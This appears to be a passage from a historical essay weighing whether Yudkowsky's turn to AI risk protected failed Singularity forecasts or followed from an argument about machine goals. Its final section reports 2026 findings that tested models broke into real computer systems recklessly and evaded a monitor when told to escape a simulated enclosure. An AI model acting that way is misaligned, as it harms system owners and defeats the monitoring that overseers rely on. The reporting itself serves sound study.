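If the turn to AI risk protected a failing belief, it should have come after a predicted date had passed, kept the central claim about superintelligence, and made that claim harder to test. If Yudkowsky made the turn because of an argument, it could have come before any predicted date had passed, and he should have been able to say what his mistake was and been worse off in some way for admitting it.

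| Question | To protect a failing belief | Because of an argument | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the turn come? | after a date lapsed | at any time | between 2000 and 2003, before the earliest target of 2005 |
| Did the central claim survive? | yes | yes, unless the argument was against it | yes |
| Did it become harder to test? | yes | perhaps | yes, as the years disappeared |
| Did he name a mistake? | no | yes | yes, in detail in 2008 |
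| Did it cost him anything? | little | something | yes, but he also gained |

The strongest evidence that the turn to AI risk wasn't a response to failed dates is that it came before 2005. Writing in 2008, Yudkowsky placed his change of mind in late 2002. The timing doesn't depend on his memory, though, because the institute had published its rule against starting any dangerous project by May 2004.

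A sceptic could answer that people often know they will miss a deadline before it arrives. By mid-2002 the institute had shelved its programming language, the large budgets Yudkowsky had hoped for had not appeared, and he can't have thought that superintelligence by 2005 was likely. "I'm not ready" would then have been a dignified way to explain why there was no program. The documents don't rule this out, and the institute's explanation in 2004, that the theory of Friendliness wasn't ready, could also have been an excuse.

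Two facts make this version less likely. Yudkowsky began work on Friendly AI around August 2000, when the institute was a few weeks old and had hardly had time to fall behind schedule. In December 2002 he was still worried that Moore's law was reducing the time he had, whereas someone looking for a way out of a deadline would have been glad to believe he had more.

The fact that the central claim survived proves very little, since we would expect that under either explanation. Yudkowsky's new argument was that an intelligent machine needn't have good goals, which gave him no reason to doubt that such a machine was possible or that it might come soon.

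He named a specific mistake, assuming that clever minds would be good ones, and his old arguments do contain it. But he described it publicly only in 2008, and it had nothing to do with his dates, which are the subject of Garfinkel's complaint about the forecasts.

How much Yudkowsky lost by the turn to AI risk is harder to judge. He had to give up the hope of being first and disown the work that had made his name. But he became the person who had seen the danger early, and he could still think of his own project as vital to everyone's survival. Having an even more important job would have made the mistake less painful to admit.

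His decision to stop naming years was a separate change, and the protective explanation fits it better. He set out his full case against naming years only in 2021, after every date on which he had based his plans had passed. Leaving out years also made his view of timing almost impossible to score. But the years began to disappear before any of them had passed, since the institute's 2004 bulletin gave none.

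Festinger's theory can also be tested against the institute's later history, because by the end of 2010 its target date had undeniably passed without a seed AI. If the theory were right, the institute should then have recruited harder. Instead, in 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Its big recruiting efforts, the blog posts on rationality and LessWrong, came before the end of 2010, and Yudkowsky had planned a book for the same purpose in 2003. MIRI did return to public outreach with a book in 2025, after the range of 2005 to 2020 had passed, but by then the progress in AI was motive enough without a failed date.

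### The writers who did not turn

Missed dates don't seem to explain why some writers began warning about AI, because the writers who missed the most dates didn't warn the most. Goertzel missed 2016, the date set by his own countdown, and then 2020. He set new dates and kept building AI. He had rejected the institute's argument in 2010, before either date passed, and the misses don't seem to have made him more receptive to it. Moravec also postponed his dates without becoming a critic of the technology.

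The writers who took the danger most seriously often did so before their predicted dates had passed. Bostrom published a paper on threats to human survival in 2002, when the period in which he had predicted superintelligence still had more than thirty years left. Legg called AI his biggest worry for the century in 2011, when he still expected it to arrive around 2025. Kurzweil has not changed his dates and remains optimistic.

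The comparison covers only a few people, who influenced one another, so it can't settle the question. But it fits the idea that a writer's view of the danger depended on whether he accepted the argument about goals, and it doesn't support the idea that failed dates shaped that view.

### Did the turn keep the group together?

The institute lasted. In 2004 it was a tiny group with very little money. Two decades later, as MIRI, it had a staff and a widely discussed book, and LessWrong had grown into a movement. The Extropy Institute, which never turned to AI risk, was defunct by 2010, according to Geraci.

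But optimists also found members and money, and found them sooner. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site in California with support from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. Goertzel eventually raised tens of millions of dollars. A group could therefore prosper in this field while still hoping for a quick Singularity, which makes it hard to say how much the turn to AI risk helped the institute.

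The ideas also attracted people whom the institute would later want to stop. According to Religion News Service, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start the company. Torres adds that the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky helped to found, led to DeepMind's first funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic began with money from people close to effective altruism, and its founders had left OpenAI because they thought it didn't care enough about safety.

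Brennan has been to parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests thought the other half were "driving humanity extinct". The turn to AI risk succeeded enormously in gaining influence. But it may have sped up the dangerous race it was meant to slow, although rich companies would probably have tried to build general AI eventually even without it.

### Did its forecasting improve?

There is little evidence that the turn to AI risk improved Yudkowsky's date forecasts. He says he now moves his guesses later, a sensible correction, but he doesn't publish them. His criticism of Cotra's forecast was partly right, and he lost money betting against AlphaGo. These two cases are too few to show whether he would do better than he did in 2001.

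The people around Yudkowsky got better at recording and checking forecasts. They gathered old predictions, and AI Impacts found and published a serious error in the best-known analysis of them. Some forecasters now give a probability for each year and record every change and the reason for it. Their forecasts may still be wrong, but nobody will have to reconstruct them from an old email, as Jim Fehlinger had to do with Yudkowsky's in 2001. This improvement came more from the community's interest in good reasoning than from any theory of Friendly AI, but that interest grew out of the turn to AI risk, since Yudkowsky wrote about rationality partly because of his own mistake.

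### Did the warning gain support of its own?

By 2026, people who had never cared about Yudkowsky's dates were finding evidence for parts of the warning about AI risk. There would be no reason to expect this if the warning existed only to rescue a failed prophecy. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models evaded a monitor more often when testers told them to escape from a weak simulated enclosure.

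These findings support the conclusion Yudkowsky reached in 2002 that a machine can be very capable without reliably doing what its makers intended. They don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Cheating on a test is far less serious than that, none of the models was a superintelligence, and in ordinary use models usually do roughly what people ask. Someone could accept all this evidence and still put the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent, as Garfinkel did in 2022, or far higher, as Yudkowsky does.

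The evidence also doesn't vindicate the early forecasts. Yudkowsky had expected a small team to build a seed AI that would secretly overtake everyone else. Instead, large companies spent heavily on training neural networks, and hundreds of millions of people were using these systems while researchers were still learning how to control them.
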